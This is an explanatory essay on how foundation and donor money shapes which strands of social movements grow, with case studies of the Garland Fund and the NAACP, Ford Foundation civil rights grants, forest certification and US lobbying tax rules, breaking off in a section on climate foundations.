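# How Funding Shapes Which Strands of a Movement Grow or Fade: Environmental Advocacy, AI Safety and Existential Risk

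## How money can favour one strand of a movement over another

Social movement funding is the money that goes to groups that want to change laws, institutions or public attitudes. It comes from members' dues, small donations, rich individuals, companies and governments. In the United States, it also comes from private foundations, which typically hold a permanent endowment and give away part of it each year. Sociologists began to study the effects of this money in earnest in the 1970s and 1980s, with the American civil rights movement as a main case, and later applied the same theories to environmental advocacy. Similar questions now come up in much younger fields, such as the effort to reduce existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and AI safety, the research and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

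A *cause area* is a problem that a set of organisations and donors work on. A *strand* is a faction within it, with its own view of the problem or of the right tactics. In a town where drivers speed past the primary school, road safety is the cause area. Some parents record speeds and take the figures to the council's engineers, while others stand in the road with banners. Researchers call the first strand an insider group, which works by negotiation and expertise, and the second an outsider group, which works by organising and protest.

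Suppose a local businesswoman offers £20,000 for safer streets. The insiders have a bank account, a budget and a plan for a better speed camera, while the outsiders have only a group chat, so the money will probably go to the insiders even if she has no opinion about tactics. If the council puts in a crossing the next year, it will be hard to tell whether her gift brought it about or whether the council was already listening to the parents she funded. Scholars have argued for half a century over the same question in cases involving larger sums.

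### What a grant can do

The simplest way for donors to change a movement with money is to fund its moderate groups. Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues (2017), in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, combined records of foundation grants from 1961 to 2000 with an inventory of the environmental organisations active in those years to compare the groups that foundations favoured with those they passed over. Foundations preferred mainstream groups that avoided protest, older groups, and groups on the northeastern seaboard. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients. By 2000, the strands outside the mainstream, chiefly environmental justice (which ties pollution to race and poverty), received over 5%.

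Funding can make a movement look more moderate after some years even if no grantee changes its mind, because the favoured groups hire and the others don't. This can happen even when donors don't dislike radicals. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Leery of Supporting Grassroots Organizing Need to Rethink How They Evaluate Such Work* says foundations can drift toward strategies that depend on a few experts and insiders, partly because people find it easier to support what they already know. *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization*, Edward Walker's 2015 review of research on foundations and movements, mentions reporting requirements that only professional groups can meet, and a foundation's worry about how a tie to a radical group would affect its own standing.

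A funder can also use its leverage to change a weaker organisation's agenda, which Megan Ming Francis (2019) calls *movement capture* in *The Price of Civil Rights*. She borrowed the word "capture" from economists who study how companies capture the agencies that regulate them. The funder may tie its money to a new goal or push the grantee to put one of its existing goals above the rest. Francis expects this leverage to be greatest when an organisation is young and funders are scarce, or when it is in financial trouble. Her case study is the Garland Fund's influence on the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation of its day.

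Funding counts as capture, though, only if the funder and the movement wanted different things beforehand. Otherwise the funder has just found a willing partner. HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) raises this complication using Karen Ferguson's history of the Ford Foundation and the Congress of Racial Equality in the 1960s. In that history, the two shared some moderate liberal ground, and the foundation did not simply co-opt the activists.

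Grants also change a group's daily work. An essay on the history site Bunk about Erica Kohl-Arenas's research lists the paperwork they bring: applications, reports, evaluations, and "logic models", which are diagrams linking each activity to an expected result. Groups hire people who can do this work. Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study of American pro-choice organisations, listed in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's annotated reading list *Soc 924*, distinguishes the entrepreneurs who found movement organisations from the professionals who stabilise them. That stability is valuable, but salaries now depend on the next grant, so a tactic that might frighten the funder also puts colleagues' jobs at risk. This professionalisation may or may not make a group timid in practice, and Walker thinks that foundations can professionalise their grantees and still help to bring about broad social change.

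Groups that only hope for a grant may also soften their demands. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy*, Francis and other scholars worry that organisers will move away from radical stances once they start to seek foundation money. If so, the effect could extend well beyond grantees, since unsuccessful applicants may have softened their demands as much as successful ones. Evidence of such self-censorship is inevitably thin, because when a group drops a demand before anyone asks, there is no contract condition or angry letter to show that funding was the reason, and the group may have had another.

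Finally, funders can withdraw their support. A membership organisation usually loses its income a few members at a time, but Walker notes that a foundation's endowment and broad mission give it wide latitude to change its priorities. A strand that depends on one foundation can therefore lose most of its income at a single board meeting, even if nobody there has turned against it. The essay on Bunk describes funders who abandon one failed initiative for the next and wear out one organisation after another. Grantees who have seen this happen to others may take care to please a funder who has never threatened them.

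### Building a field: forest certification

The discussion so far has taken the existing organisations as given. *Field building* means creating or reorganising a whole set of organisations and institutions. Tim Bartley's *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007) brought the idea into this debate. It studies forest certification, in which inspectors check a forest against a standard and wood from forests that meet it carries a label. The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, sets the standards and authorises the inspectors.

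Foundations funded both the certification of forest products and the demand for them. In 1992, before the Forest Stewardship Council existed, the MacArthur Foundation gave $100,000 "to establish an international organization" that would monitor certification. Three more grants, listed on the foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council* page, brought the total to $900,000 by 1999. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry* dates the fund's involvement to 1994, with grants to the council for accrediting certifiers and developing regional standards. In 1997 the two foundations supported a North American buyers group meant to raise corporate demand. The MacArthur Foundation's *Certified Forest Products Council* page lists $766,000 for an organisation on the demand side between 1997 and 1999, nearly as much as the Forest Stewardship Council received. This included $31,000 to coordinate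 public service announcements by celebrities. The Rockefeller fund also paid two environmental groups to reach grassroots forest advocates, who might otherwise have been hostile to the scheme.

Protest created a demand for certification that the grants could not. Certification was costly and generally did not win companies a higher price, as the Society of Environmental Journalists reported at the time. But activists had been picketing Home Depot, the largest lumber retailer in the United States, over wood from old-growth forests, and the chain promised to give preference to suppliers of certified wood by the end of 2002. Producers who wanted its business now had a reason to pay for an inspection. In the National Wildlife Federation's *Growing Greener Forests*, an official of the council recommended certification to cautious companies because they would be "less likely to have protesters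 camp out at their door". Retailers had little reason to care about the label without the pickets, but it gave them a more definite concession to offer than they would otherwise have had. Walker quotes Bartley's description of protest and market-based governance as "at times synergistic rather than contradictory".

The foundations paid for certification and not for groups that might boycott timber companies, and in that respect they behaved like any funder that prefers moderates. But choosing moderate groups only changes the sizes of existing groups, and here the accrediting body and the buyers group were new. Once they existed, a picket outside a shop could now lead to a purchasing policy, even if the campaigners had never taken foundation money.

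It is less clear how much credit the foundations deserve. *Certifying Forests and Factories* (Bartley, 2003) compared timber with clothing and found that private certification emerged in both industries, with movement campaigns against companies as one of two main causes. Forest grants cannot explain certification in the clothing industry. The partnership between protest and certification may also have been temporary. *Trading in Credibility*, a critical history of the scheme, describes consumer activism waning after the early years while trade networks rose and the balance of power shifted.

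Field building can also help challengers. In *How Foundations' Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement*, Perrin Elkind analysed 8,103 grants that five large foundations made between 1990 and 2005, along with interviews and archives. From the 1950s, the Ford and Rockefeller foundations had helped establish a population field that aimed to reduce births through contraception. Feminists wanted to replace that aim with women's health and equality, and they succeeded at the 1994 United Nations population conference. Ford, Rockefeller and MacArthur helped them, partly by getting them access to the UN. Elkind thinks the foundations' support at critical moments was instrumental, but does not regard them as the most important actors. Some of the support was accidental, since three of the five funders resisted the movement and still helped spread its ideas.

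### Rival theories

*Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) argues that movements need money, time and organisation, which are not always available, whereas grievances nearly always are. Sociologists had previously explained movements mostly by grievances. The paper's theory, *resource mobilisation*, gives much weight to "conscience constituents", supporters who contribute without standing to gain themselves. When they give more money, more organisations form and compete for it, and new entrants in a crowded field adopt narrower goals. On this view, money explains much of why a movement has the strands it has.

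Pamela Oliver, the sociologist behind the Wisconsin reading list, notes that people have cited the article as claiming that only resources matter. She judges some of its hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful. Her list also includes a good counterexample to the idea that only resources matter, Marshall Ganz's study of the attempts to unionise California's farm workers between 1959 and 1966. The upstart United Farm Workers succeeded while a better-resourced rival failed. Ganz argues that the upstart's leaders made better strategy because they were better informed and more motivated.

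*Resource dependence* theory, set out by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), holds that an organisation is open to outside control to the extent that it badly needs a resource, the supplier has discretion over who gets it, and there are few other suppliers. Francis's conditions for movement capture look much like a special case. But the theory applies to pressure in any direction, so a radical donor could push a dependent grantee toward radicalism by the same means.

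Those who hold the *social control* view expect foundations to favour moderates. Marshall (2015), in *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control*, argues that the big foundations promoted incremental reform to protect the long-term interests of the wealthy people who dominated their boards. This view is harder to reconcile with Elkind's case, where foundations helped a movement to overturn an approach that two of them had built. It is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory if its defenders reply that any reform a foundation supports must be harmless to its founders.

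*Channeling* is the tendency of outside funding to move a movement toward moderate goals and professional organisations, whether or not the funder intends it. The term comes from J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, who found in 1986 that elite money for the black movement had gone mostly to moderates. Social control theorists would expect the same pattern of grants but think funders intend the effect, so a list of recipients cannot show which explanation is right.

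Causation may also run mostly the other way, with money going to strands that are already succeeding. Walker tested a similar idea on the charitable foundations of large American health companies from 1995 to 2007. The foundations' giving rose the year after the number of disease advocacy groups rose, which suggests that the donors were responding to the groups. They also responded to other donors. A 10% rise in giving by the non-corporate health foundations in a company's home area was associated with a rise of about 8.5% in its own foundation's giving. Walker considers pressure from peers and parent companies the stronger influence. That ranking is a bit shaky, because the statistical models behind it cover different numbers of observations and explain similar shares of the variation, 18% and 19%. The figures also count all of a foundation's gifts, including those to museums and universities,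 so they are only indirect evidence of how donors choose between strands.

Money can also favour a strand less directly. In 1984, Herbert Haines found that outside donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations as others became more radical. This is a *radical flank effect*, the helpful or harmful effect that a movement's radical groups have on support for its moderate ones, and researchers have since tested it in experiments. Here one strand receives money in response to what another does, but that money can still change the movement. Donors may start funding a strand that was already growing and, by funding only its moderates, affect how it develops.

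### How American tax law tilts giving

Some of the pattern comes from US tax law rather than anyone's politics. Donors to a 501(c)(3) organisation, an ordinary charity, can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but lobbying cannot be a substantial part of the charity's work. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide written for Congress, explains that a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation may lobby without limit. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are generally not deductible as charitable contributions, according to the US tax authority's page *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* (IRS).

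The difference is large for a rich donor. Under the rules in force since the start of 2026, a taxpayer in the top bracket saves at most 35 cents for each deducted dollar and cannot deduct the first 0.5% of income given away (Kraschel and York, 2025, *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*). Above that floor, a $1 million gift to a charity costs the donor $650,000. A gift to a 501(c)(4) group is not deductible, so the same $650,000 gives the group only $650,000. Research and public education therefore get about 54% more money than lobbying for the same after-tax cost, regardless of which works better.

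Charities may do a limited amount of lobbying. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a sliding scale of allowances for charities that choose to have their lobbying measured by spending. A charity with a budget of $2 million may spend $250,000 on lobbying. The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million, so one with a budget of $100 million may spend only 1% of its budget on lobbying. Chung adds that appeals to the public to press legislators may take up no more than a quarter of the allowance. An insider group that talks to legislators directly can therefore use its full allowance, while an outsider group that works only through such appeals can use just a quarter. Fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen this method, by a count from 2012. For the others, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of their activities, a limit with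 no fixed threshold, which probably makes some boards cautious.

Private foundations face stricter rules. They pay a 20% tax on any money they spend on lobbying, and a further 100% if they do not correct the expenditure in time. A manager who knowingly agreed to it can also owe a penalty. Foundations can still support groups that lobby. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* allows a foundation to give unrestricted money to a charity that lobbies, provided the foundation does not earmark the grant for lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, it may also fund a project up to the non-lobbying part of its budget, so it may give up to $400,000 to a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying. A foundation may also give to a 501(c)(4) group, but the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* requires it to take formal responsibility for how the group spends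 the grant.

Nonpartisan research, discussion of broad social issues without reference to particular legislation, and contact with executive agencies about matters other than legislation generally do not count as lobbying. The law therefore encourages funders to support studies and regulatory work over campaigns for a particular bill. This does not necessarily favour moderates over radicals. The limits apply to a polite, technical campaign for an ambitious statute but not to a lawful picket outside a timber retailer, so the lobbying tax cannot explain a foundation's refusal to fund the picket. Groups can get around part of the problem by pairing a charity for research with a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, an arrangement the Supreme Court pointed to in 1983 when it upheld the restrictions. They still have to find donors who will fund the 501(c)(4) without a tax deduction.

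### Measuring funder concentration

If dependence on a single source makes a group easier to steer, it helps to have a measure of how few sources a field has. *Funder concentration* is the degree to which a field's money comes from a few of them. The usual index takes each funder's share of the total, squares it, and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. A field with one funder scores 1, and a field with ten equal funders scores 0.1. If three funders provide 70%, 20% and 10% of the money, H is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal funders that would give the same score, in this case about 1.9. By this measure, the field's funding is slightly more concentrated than if it came from two equal funders, even though it has three.

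The index is easy to misread. If the 70% funder leaves, the field loses 70% of its money, but the index hardly moves. The other two funders now provide two thirds and one third of what remains, so H becomes 0.56 and the number of equal funders falls only from 1.9 to 1.8. *Regranting*, which means giving money to an intermediary that decides who receives it, can make funding look less concentrated than it is. If the 20% funder is an intermediary that gets all its money from the 70% funder, the true shares are 90% and 10%, H is 0.82, and there are in effect 1.2 funders. An average for a whole cause area can also hide a strand with only one donor. Finally, the index treats funders as independent, but Walker's finding that health foundations raised their giving when their neighbours did suggests that they often are not.

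Jenkins and colleagues found that 20 environmental groups received over half of all grants. This shows concentration among recipients, not necessarily among funders, because many funders can favour the same few groups.

### Four tests of cause and effect

A high score shows that a funder could have changed a movement. The timing of its grants is a first check on whether it did. If a strand grew before the grants came, the grants did not start its growth. MacArthur's first grant for certification came a year before the Forest Stewardship Council was founded, so it could have contributed to the founding. Rockefeller's came a year after, so it may have helped the council grow but cannot have created it. Even an early grant is weak evidence of influence, because a shrewd donor may have seen where the movement was already heading.

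The effect of funding is often clearer when a funder withdraws. A strand that existed because of the money should shrink, while one with independent support should find members or other donors. But funders tend to leave strands that are already doing badly, and in those cases the decline explains the withdrawal. The best evidence comes from funders who leave for reasons unrelated to the field, such as the collapse of the donor's fortune. Survival after the grants end is also ambiguous, since it may show that the grants built an institution that can live on fees.

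Comparison can rule out some explanations that timing leaves open. Two strands of the same cause experience the same elections and news. If one depends on foundations and the other on its members, yet both become more moderate in the same years, the foundations are probably not the reason. Bartley's comparison of forests with clothing works in a similar way. Such comparisons are never quite fair, because a group that refuses foundation money probably differed from the others before anyone offered it any.

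Internal documents, such as minutes, letters, draft proposals and grant conditions, can show what a group wanted before the money arrived. Researchers need to know this above all to tell whether a funder captured the group or already agreed with it. Francis compared the archives of funder and grantee and found significant discrepancies between the two accounts, which is a good reason not to rely on only one. A funder's public history can be frank, as when the Rockefeller fund explains why it paid for outreach to grassroots advocates, but the fund wrote that account afterwards and about a success. For movements that are still active, most private papers remain closed, so researchers have to work from grant databases, public statements and what former staff will tell them.

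## The NAACP, the Garland Fund and later foundation support for civil rights

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded in 1909, spent its first two decades working mainly to protect Black Americans from lynching and other mob violence. Its leaders thought that votes, jobs and housing would be of little use to people whom a mob could kill without punishment. James Weldon Johnson, who ran the organisation in the 1920s, had experienced mob violence himself. In 1901 armed white men seized and beat him in a Florida park because they mistook the light-skinned Black journalist beside him for a white woman (Witt 2020, draft chapter).

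The campaign against lynching began in 1916 and achieved more than its organisers had reason to expect. Presidents Wilson and Harding, both reluctant at first, publicly condemned lynching. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed the Dyer anti-lynching bill by a two-thirds majority, but the Senate did not pass it. In 1923 the Supreme Court ruled in *Moore v. Dempsey* that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair.

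According to *The Price of Civil Rights*, no foundation had given to the NAACP before 1922, and no donor had given it as much as $1,000. Wealthy people thought it was too radical. The more cautious National Urban League had support from five foundations, including Rockefeller and Carnegie.

### A radical donor

In 1920 a Harvard undergraduate named Charles Garland refused about $1 million from his father's estate because he thought private property was the main cause of unhappiness. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept the money and let a board of radicals give it away. The American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund, opened in 1922, and the rising stock market nearly doubled its money by the end of the decade (Witt, 2022, *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*). Its directors included union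 organisers, socialists, a few Communists and Johnson, the only Black director. Garland told them not to use grants to control anybody's policy.

The fund first supported the NAACP's existing work. It gave $2,500 in October 1922, and another $865.50 three months later, for publicity supporting the Dyer bill, including full-page newspaper advertisements that called lynching "The Shame of America". In 1924 Johnson sent the directors five recommendations, in this order: more publicity against lynching, a legal defence fund, two proposals on Black workers and farmers, and help in winning a fair share of public money for Black schools. The fund later gave W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine *The Crisis*, $5,000 to study school spending in the South.

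In May 1929 the fund's directors agreed to stop taking applications and to consider only projects that a director or one of their committees sponsored. The fund's treasurer, the lawyer Morris Ernst, had complained that hardly any project excited them. Francis regards this as the turning point, because the fund could now design a programme and look for someone to carry it out. Dudziak (2025), a legal historian who reviewed Witt's book on the fund, would prefer today's rich to give their money away without a master plan.

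A committee of Johnson, Ernst and the magazine editor Lewis Gannett took charge of grants for Black causes. In October 1929 it proposed giving the NAACP roughly $300,000 for a campaign over schools, voting, railways and juries. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work on lynching. By May 1930 the committee had dropped that item and cut the plan to $100,000, for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing. The board approved the plan by six votes to five.

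Then the fund's investments collapsed. In 1931 it warned the NAACP that it could not keep its promise. The committee later asked for $20,000 for schools and transport, and the board approved $10,000, with a possible further $10,000 if the fund's finances recovered. Charles Hamilton Houston, who became the NAACP's full-time lawyer in 1934, thought this was too little for two national campaigns and recommended concentrating on schools. Witt estimates that the fund paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000 it had promised.

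### The minutes and the letters

Francis calls this movement capture. She read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940, about 11 meetings a year, and coded them by subject. Racial violence came up more often than labour, education or voting in every year up to 1931, after which education rose sharply. The timing fits her argument, since the grant came in 1930. But a board that has just won money for school lawsuits will talk more about schools no matter who chose the subject, so the minutes can't establish who chose it.

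The letters are closer to the decision. On 8 March 1930 Ernst scolded Walter White, Johnson's colleague at the NAACP, for being slow with cost estimates. White told Johnson that earlier memoranda had covered the costs. Johnson advised him to find out what Ernst had in mind, and guessed that Ernst wanted "the legalistic ones, but you ought to make ours". White then wrote to Ernst that if Ernst would be specific, "I will give you what you want". On 28 March he sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested" and said he had "no pride of authorship".

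Here a grantee is writing what its funder asked for, and Johnson's "ours" suggests that the NAACP had plans of its own. There is much less about lynching in the letters. In the passages that Francis quotes, nobody asks to put lynching back. White complains about vagueness and costs, and the two people he names as ready to sue came from voting cases. Francis also takes a list White had drawn up in January, which began with racial violence and left out education, as a sign that he disapproved of the new plan. That may be right, but Johnson had asked him what the NAACP was doing about labour, so it is not very surprising that he left out education.

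A smaller dispute gives clearer evidence of the fund overriding its grantee. In June 1930, Du Bois complained that the grant contained nothing for *The Crisis*. White answered that he had included money for the magazine in his draft, but that it had been "excluded" when the proposal went to the fund's board. The fund also held three of the five seats on the joint committee that was to oversee the grant.

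Johnson led the NAACP and sat on the Garland Fund's committee, so it is hard to separate the two sides. Francis thinks that Johnson, as the only Black director, had to be careful around richer and more powerful white colleagues, which is plausible. But according to her footnote, it was Johnson who wrote, in a June 1930 synopsis, that "the first offensive would best be launched" against unequal school funding. He may have been making the best of a decision already made, or he may have thought schools were the best place to start.

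### Other reasons for the turn to schools

Defeat in Congress may have gradually moved the NAACP away from fighting lynching, but the shift was not immediate. Racial violence still came first in the board's minutes for nine years after the Dyer bill failed. Witt describes Johnson giving up on Congress for a time and trying to change public opinion instead. NAACP leaders also believed that the newspaper advertisements had sharply reduced lynchings by the middle of the decade, and a problem that seems to be shrinking can become a lower priority when money is scarce. The NAACP never dropped the cause altogether and later tried again to get a federal law, though most of its resources were committed to the school cases.

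The NAACP also had legal plans before the Garland Fund did. In February 1923 its board considered a defence fund of $25,000 to $50,000, a range that includes the sum the Garland Fund eventually paid for the litigation campaign. So the Garland Fund did not turn a protest group into a litigating one. It could have changed the subject of the lawsuits, since schools had come last on Johnson's list in 1924.

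Witt attributes the fund's turn to civil rights to its poor results with labour. By 1929 it had spent heavily on strikes that failed. Most unions in the American Federation of Labor barred Black workers, whom employers could use to break strikes. Ernst and Johnson told the board that money for the labour movement would be wasted until someone dealt with race. The theory was that better schools and legal protection would make Black workers easier to organise. Adams (2025), in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, quotes the committee's hope of "creating a psychological atmosphere favorable to bold, aggressive action".

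Much of this evidence comes from people who were asking for money. Some of the fund's directors had objected that the NAACP had "no labor program", so Du Bois prepared twelve pages on his magazine's coverage of Black workers, and White described the school campaign as a way to put Black labourers on an equal footing with white ones. They may have believed this, but an organisation captured by its funder would have written much the same thing. Johnson's argument that schools would bring Black workers into industry dates from a letter to the fund in December 1924, when he already knew what its directors liked.

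The grant paid Nathan Margold, a young lawyer, to work out how to challenge the Southern states, which spent far less on Black schools than on white ones. Margold saw that suing each school district for equal spending, the obvious course, would mean separate trials in hundreds of districts, each with its own facts, followed by repeated disputes with officials who resumed unequal spending. His 1931 report proposed to attack compulsory segregation instead. If Black and white children could attend the same schools, officials would find it harder to give the white children more. A victory would also redirect tax money on a scale that no private donor could match. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, therefore describes the report as a plan about power, while many critics have seen it as reflecting a narrow interest in formal rights.

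The minority in the six-to-five vote were Communists and their allies on the board, including Baldwin. Witt (2025) explains in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* that they wanted to support groups that promoted the party's programme of self-determination for the "Black Belt" of the South. They were not holding out for the campaign against lynching. One Communist on the fund later called Houston an "Uncle Tom", according to Adams. The NAACP's lawsuits were the moderate option within the fund, and Garland himself thought the NAACP was not radical enough.

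Witt once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the fund. In 2025, after finishing his book *The Radical Fund*, he preferred the phrase "mutual remaking", meaning that Black organisations learned from the unions the fund supported, and the unions learned how much white workers' racism stood in their way. This is probably a fair description of the fund's wider circle. It doesn't quite answer Francis, though, because two groups can influence each other a great deal while one of them still decides what the money is for.

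Francis cites the historian Kenneth Mack's remark that, after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, scholars began to imagine that something like *Brown* had always been the Black bar's central aim. Her warning against hindsight is a good one, but she also says that *Brown* would never have happened without the Garland Fund's money, which is a strong claim to make about $30,000. The NAACP and its legal arm, the Legal Defense Fund, kept the cases going for about two decades, mostly with other money. The grant did pay for Margold's plan and Houston's early work, so it may well have determined where the campaign began.

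The Depression is close to a fair test, because the fund lost its money for reasons unrelated to civil rights. If the grant alone had kept the NAACP focused on schools, lynching should have regained its old place as the money ran out. Instead the campaign narrowed to schools and outlived the fund, which closed in 1941. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of capture, but a grant can set a direction that the people it pays for then keep to. White protested in 1933 when the fund dropped the other issues, yet by the time the money ran short the NAACP had a plan and would soon have a lawyer committed to it.

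Francis makes a good case that the fund's offer moved schools to the front of the NAACP's legal work, but a weaker one that it did so against the wishes of the NAACP's leaders. Resource dependence theory fits the episode well, since the NAACP badly needed money and had almost nowhere else to get it. The social control view fits poorly, because the fund's directors hoped to transform capitalism, and nearly three fifths of their grants to Black organisations were for labour organising. The school grant moved the NAACP toward professional legal work, which is consistent with channeling, but the fund as a whole gave freely to radicals.

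### Whether donors followed protest

By the 1960s the movement had many more organisations and donors, and sociologists could look for patterns across them. Herbert Haines studied whether militant groups frightened donors away from moderate ones by measuring "exogenous income", meaning money from outside sources. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of the book that followed Haines's 1984 article, lists these sources as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies, social and fraternal groups, and government. The moderates' outside income rose as the radicals became more prominent, and outside support for the whole movement grew along with press coverage of militant action. If militancy had damaged the cause in donors' eyes, the moderates' outside income should have fallen.

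Malcolm X had described the mechanism in 1965, when he said he had come to Selma to make Martin Luther King's job easier, because white people might listen to King once they saw the alternative. Haines's figures support a positive radical flank effect, but we cannot tell from income totals why each donor gave. The Civil Rights Act, urban riots and a new president at the Ford Foundation came in the same years and may also have affected giving, and one very large donor could account for much of a rise in income.

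Jenkins and Eckert, whose 1986 study gave channeling its name, also compared the timing of foundation grants and protest, and concluded that grants had mostly followed protest. Jenkins and Abigail Halcli later looked at social movement grants from 1953 to 1990 and found foundation support "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism" (quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*), meaning protest by the affected people themselves.

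There were exceptions. According to the same essay, the Field Foundation began to support the NAACP in 1953, and two other foundations paid that year for voter education at the Highlander Center, a training school for activists in Tennessee. Those grants came before the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, so foundations may have helped a little to make the later protests possible. But the grants were small compared with later ones, and they do not change the general order of events.

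Public money also seems to have followed protest. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) reports a study by three social scientists, which found that counties where the civil rights movement was active received almost 50% more federal anti-poverty money in the 1960s than counties where it was not. The amount rose with the movement's level of activity. Counties with strong movements may have differed in other ways that attracted federal money, so protest may not explain the whole gap.

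These findings count against the idea that outside money started the movement. Channeling could still have occurred, because a foundation that starts giving after protests have begun can decide which organisations have an office and paid staff five years later. Whether its money also changes those organisations' goals is a separate question.

### The Ford Foundation chooses its partners

The Ford Foundation, then the largest in the world, came late to civil rights. An essay by the Rockefeller Archive Center describes race as close to a forbidden subject among Ford's staff in the early 1960s. In 1965 Christopher Edley, Ford's first Black programme officer, argued that the foundation should do more and surveyed the possible grantees. He judged that none of the more militant groups could give the movement capable, continuing leadership, and he saw a chance to "reduce the dominant role of the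 man in the street". He may have worded this for a president who did not want to fund civil rights at all. McGeorge Bundy, who took over as president in 1966, supported funding it. Between 1965 and 1970 the share of Ford's domestic programme money going to grants relating to Black Americans rose from 2.5% to 40%.

The largest sums went to the National Urban League and the NAACP's legal arm. These are some of the main grants from 1966 to 1969, as the Rockefeller Archive Center gives them:

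| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Urban League | Housing projects | $1,500,000 |
| National Urban League | Headquarters building | $600,000 |
| National Urban League | Family planning education | $375,000 |
| NAACP Legal Defense Fund | General support | $1,150,000 |
| NAACP Legal Defense Fund | Legal aid office for the poor | $1,000,000 |
| Congress of Racial Equality, Cleveland | Education and voter registration | $475,000 |
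| Southern Christian Leadership Conference | Training for ministers | $230,000 |

The first two organisations received $4.6 million of the $5.3 million in the table. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, one of the more radical groups, never received money from Ford. By 1970 the Urban League was getting just over $4 million a year, while none of the five other civil rights organisations the essay compares came near $500,000.

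Ford's internal papers show the staff's motives, which can't be inferred from Haines's totals. As riots peaked in 1967, staff members tried to strengthen the moderates against the extremes, a clear case of the radical flank effect. A strategy paper from that year also proposed to help the Congress of Racial Equality and King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference with "rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action". Channeling, as Jenkins and Eckert use the term, can be unintended, but here the staff wrote down their intention. This is some of the best evidence available for the social control view, which Marshall defends. It shows that Ford's staff wanted calmer and better-organised grantees, but not that they wanted to protect the fortunes of the rich.

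It is also more evidence of Ford selecting moderate groups than of Ford making groups moderate. The Urban League had been moderate for decades before Ford funded it, so the money only made it bigger. Ford did try to change the two more militant groups, but soon gave up. A Ford officer who attended the ministers' training in Miami in 1968 complained of poor planning and too much rhetoric, and spent three pages assuring his superiors that the event had nothing to do with a planned march on Washington. King's organisation got no further programme grants.

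The Cleveland grant caused more trouble. It paid for a voter registration drive in Black neighbourhoods there, and a few months later voters elected Carl Stokes the first Black mayor of a major American city. Critics accused Ford of swinging the vote. White supremacists had already called for a boycott of Ford cars, although the foundation was independent of the motor company, and in 1969 members of Congress questioned Bundy about the grant. The staff concluded that trying to moderate such groups was not worth the political backlash. Punishment from the right had pushed the foundation further toward safe grantees, an effect that neither channeling nor social control theory quite describes.

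Ford had used local organisations to manage urban problems before. Its Gray Areas programme, which tested new ways to deal with urban poverty, required committees of local nonprofits to run projects on education and youth crime. HistPhil cites several historians who found that public and private funders cut back their support for grassroots action once residents began to demand money and power, and turned to more conventional approaches such as community development corporations. A list of final grantees would not show that these funders had begun with a more radical idea and retreated from it.

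By 1970 Ford's staff had settled on lawsuits and economic development as their main approach to race. A 1976 internal evaluation said that because test cases affect large groups at once, the litigation dollar "tends to buy more than the community development dollar". The legal scholar David Pozen has suggested that changes in tax law since 1969 pushed foundations toward litigation. Witt doubts this, because a movement that needs both lawsuits and organising might spend the savings from cheaper lawsuits on both. He allows that a tax advantage could help one faction when factions disagree about the right mix. The tax changes cannot have started Ford's shift, because Ford began its large effort to build public interest law firms in 1967.

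That effort had cost nearly $31 million by 1976 and reached well beyond civil rights. Ford helped create or strengthen legal organisations for Mexican Americans, Native Americans and women. It also supported the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund in their early years, and both used the same method in environmental advocacy.

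## Climate foundations after 2007: carbon pricing, renewables and the grassroots share

The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund became two of the main insider groups on climate change. By the late 2000s, both received money from a small set of foundations that had agreed on a common plan and pooled part of their giving. Critics have blamed these foundations for the failure of a national climate bill in 2010 and for neglecting nuclear power and grassroots groups.

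### Pooling the money

The Energy Foundation began in 1991 with large grants from the Rockefeller Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the MacArthur Foundation. The Hewlett and Packard foundations contributed later. Its staff regranted the money to groups that promoted renewable energy and energy efficiency. In *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet (2018) explains that pooling their money helped donors avoid duplicating each other's grants and let grantees make one application instead of several.

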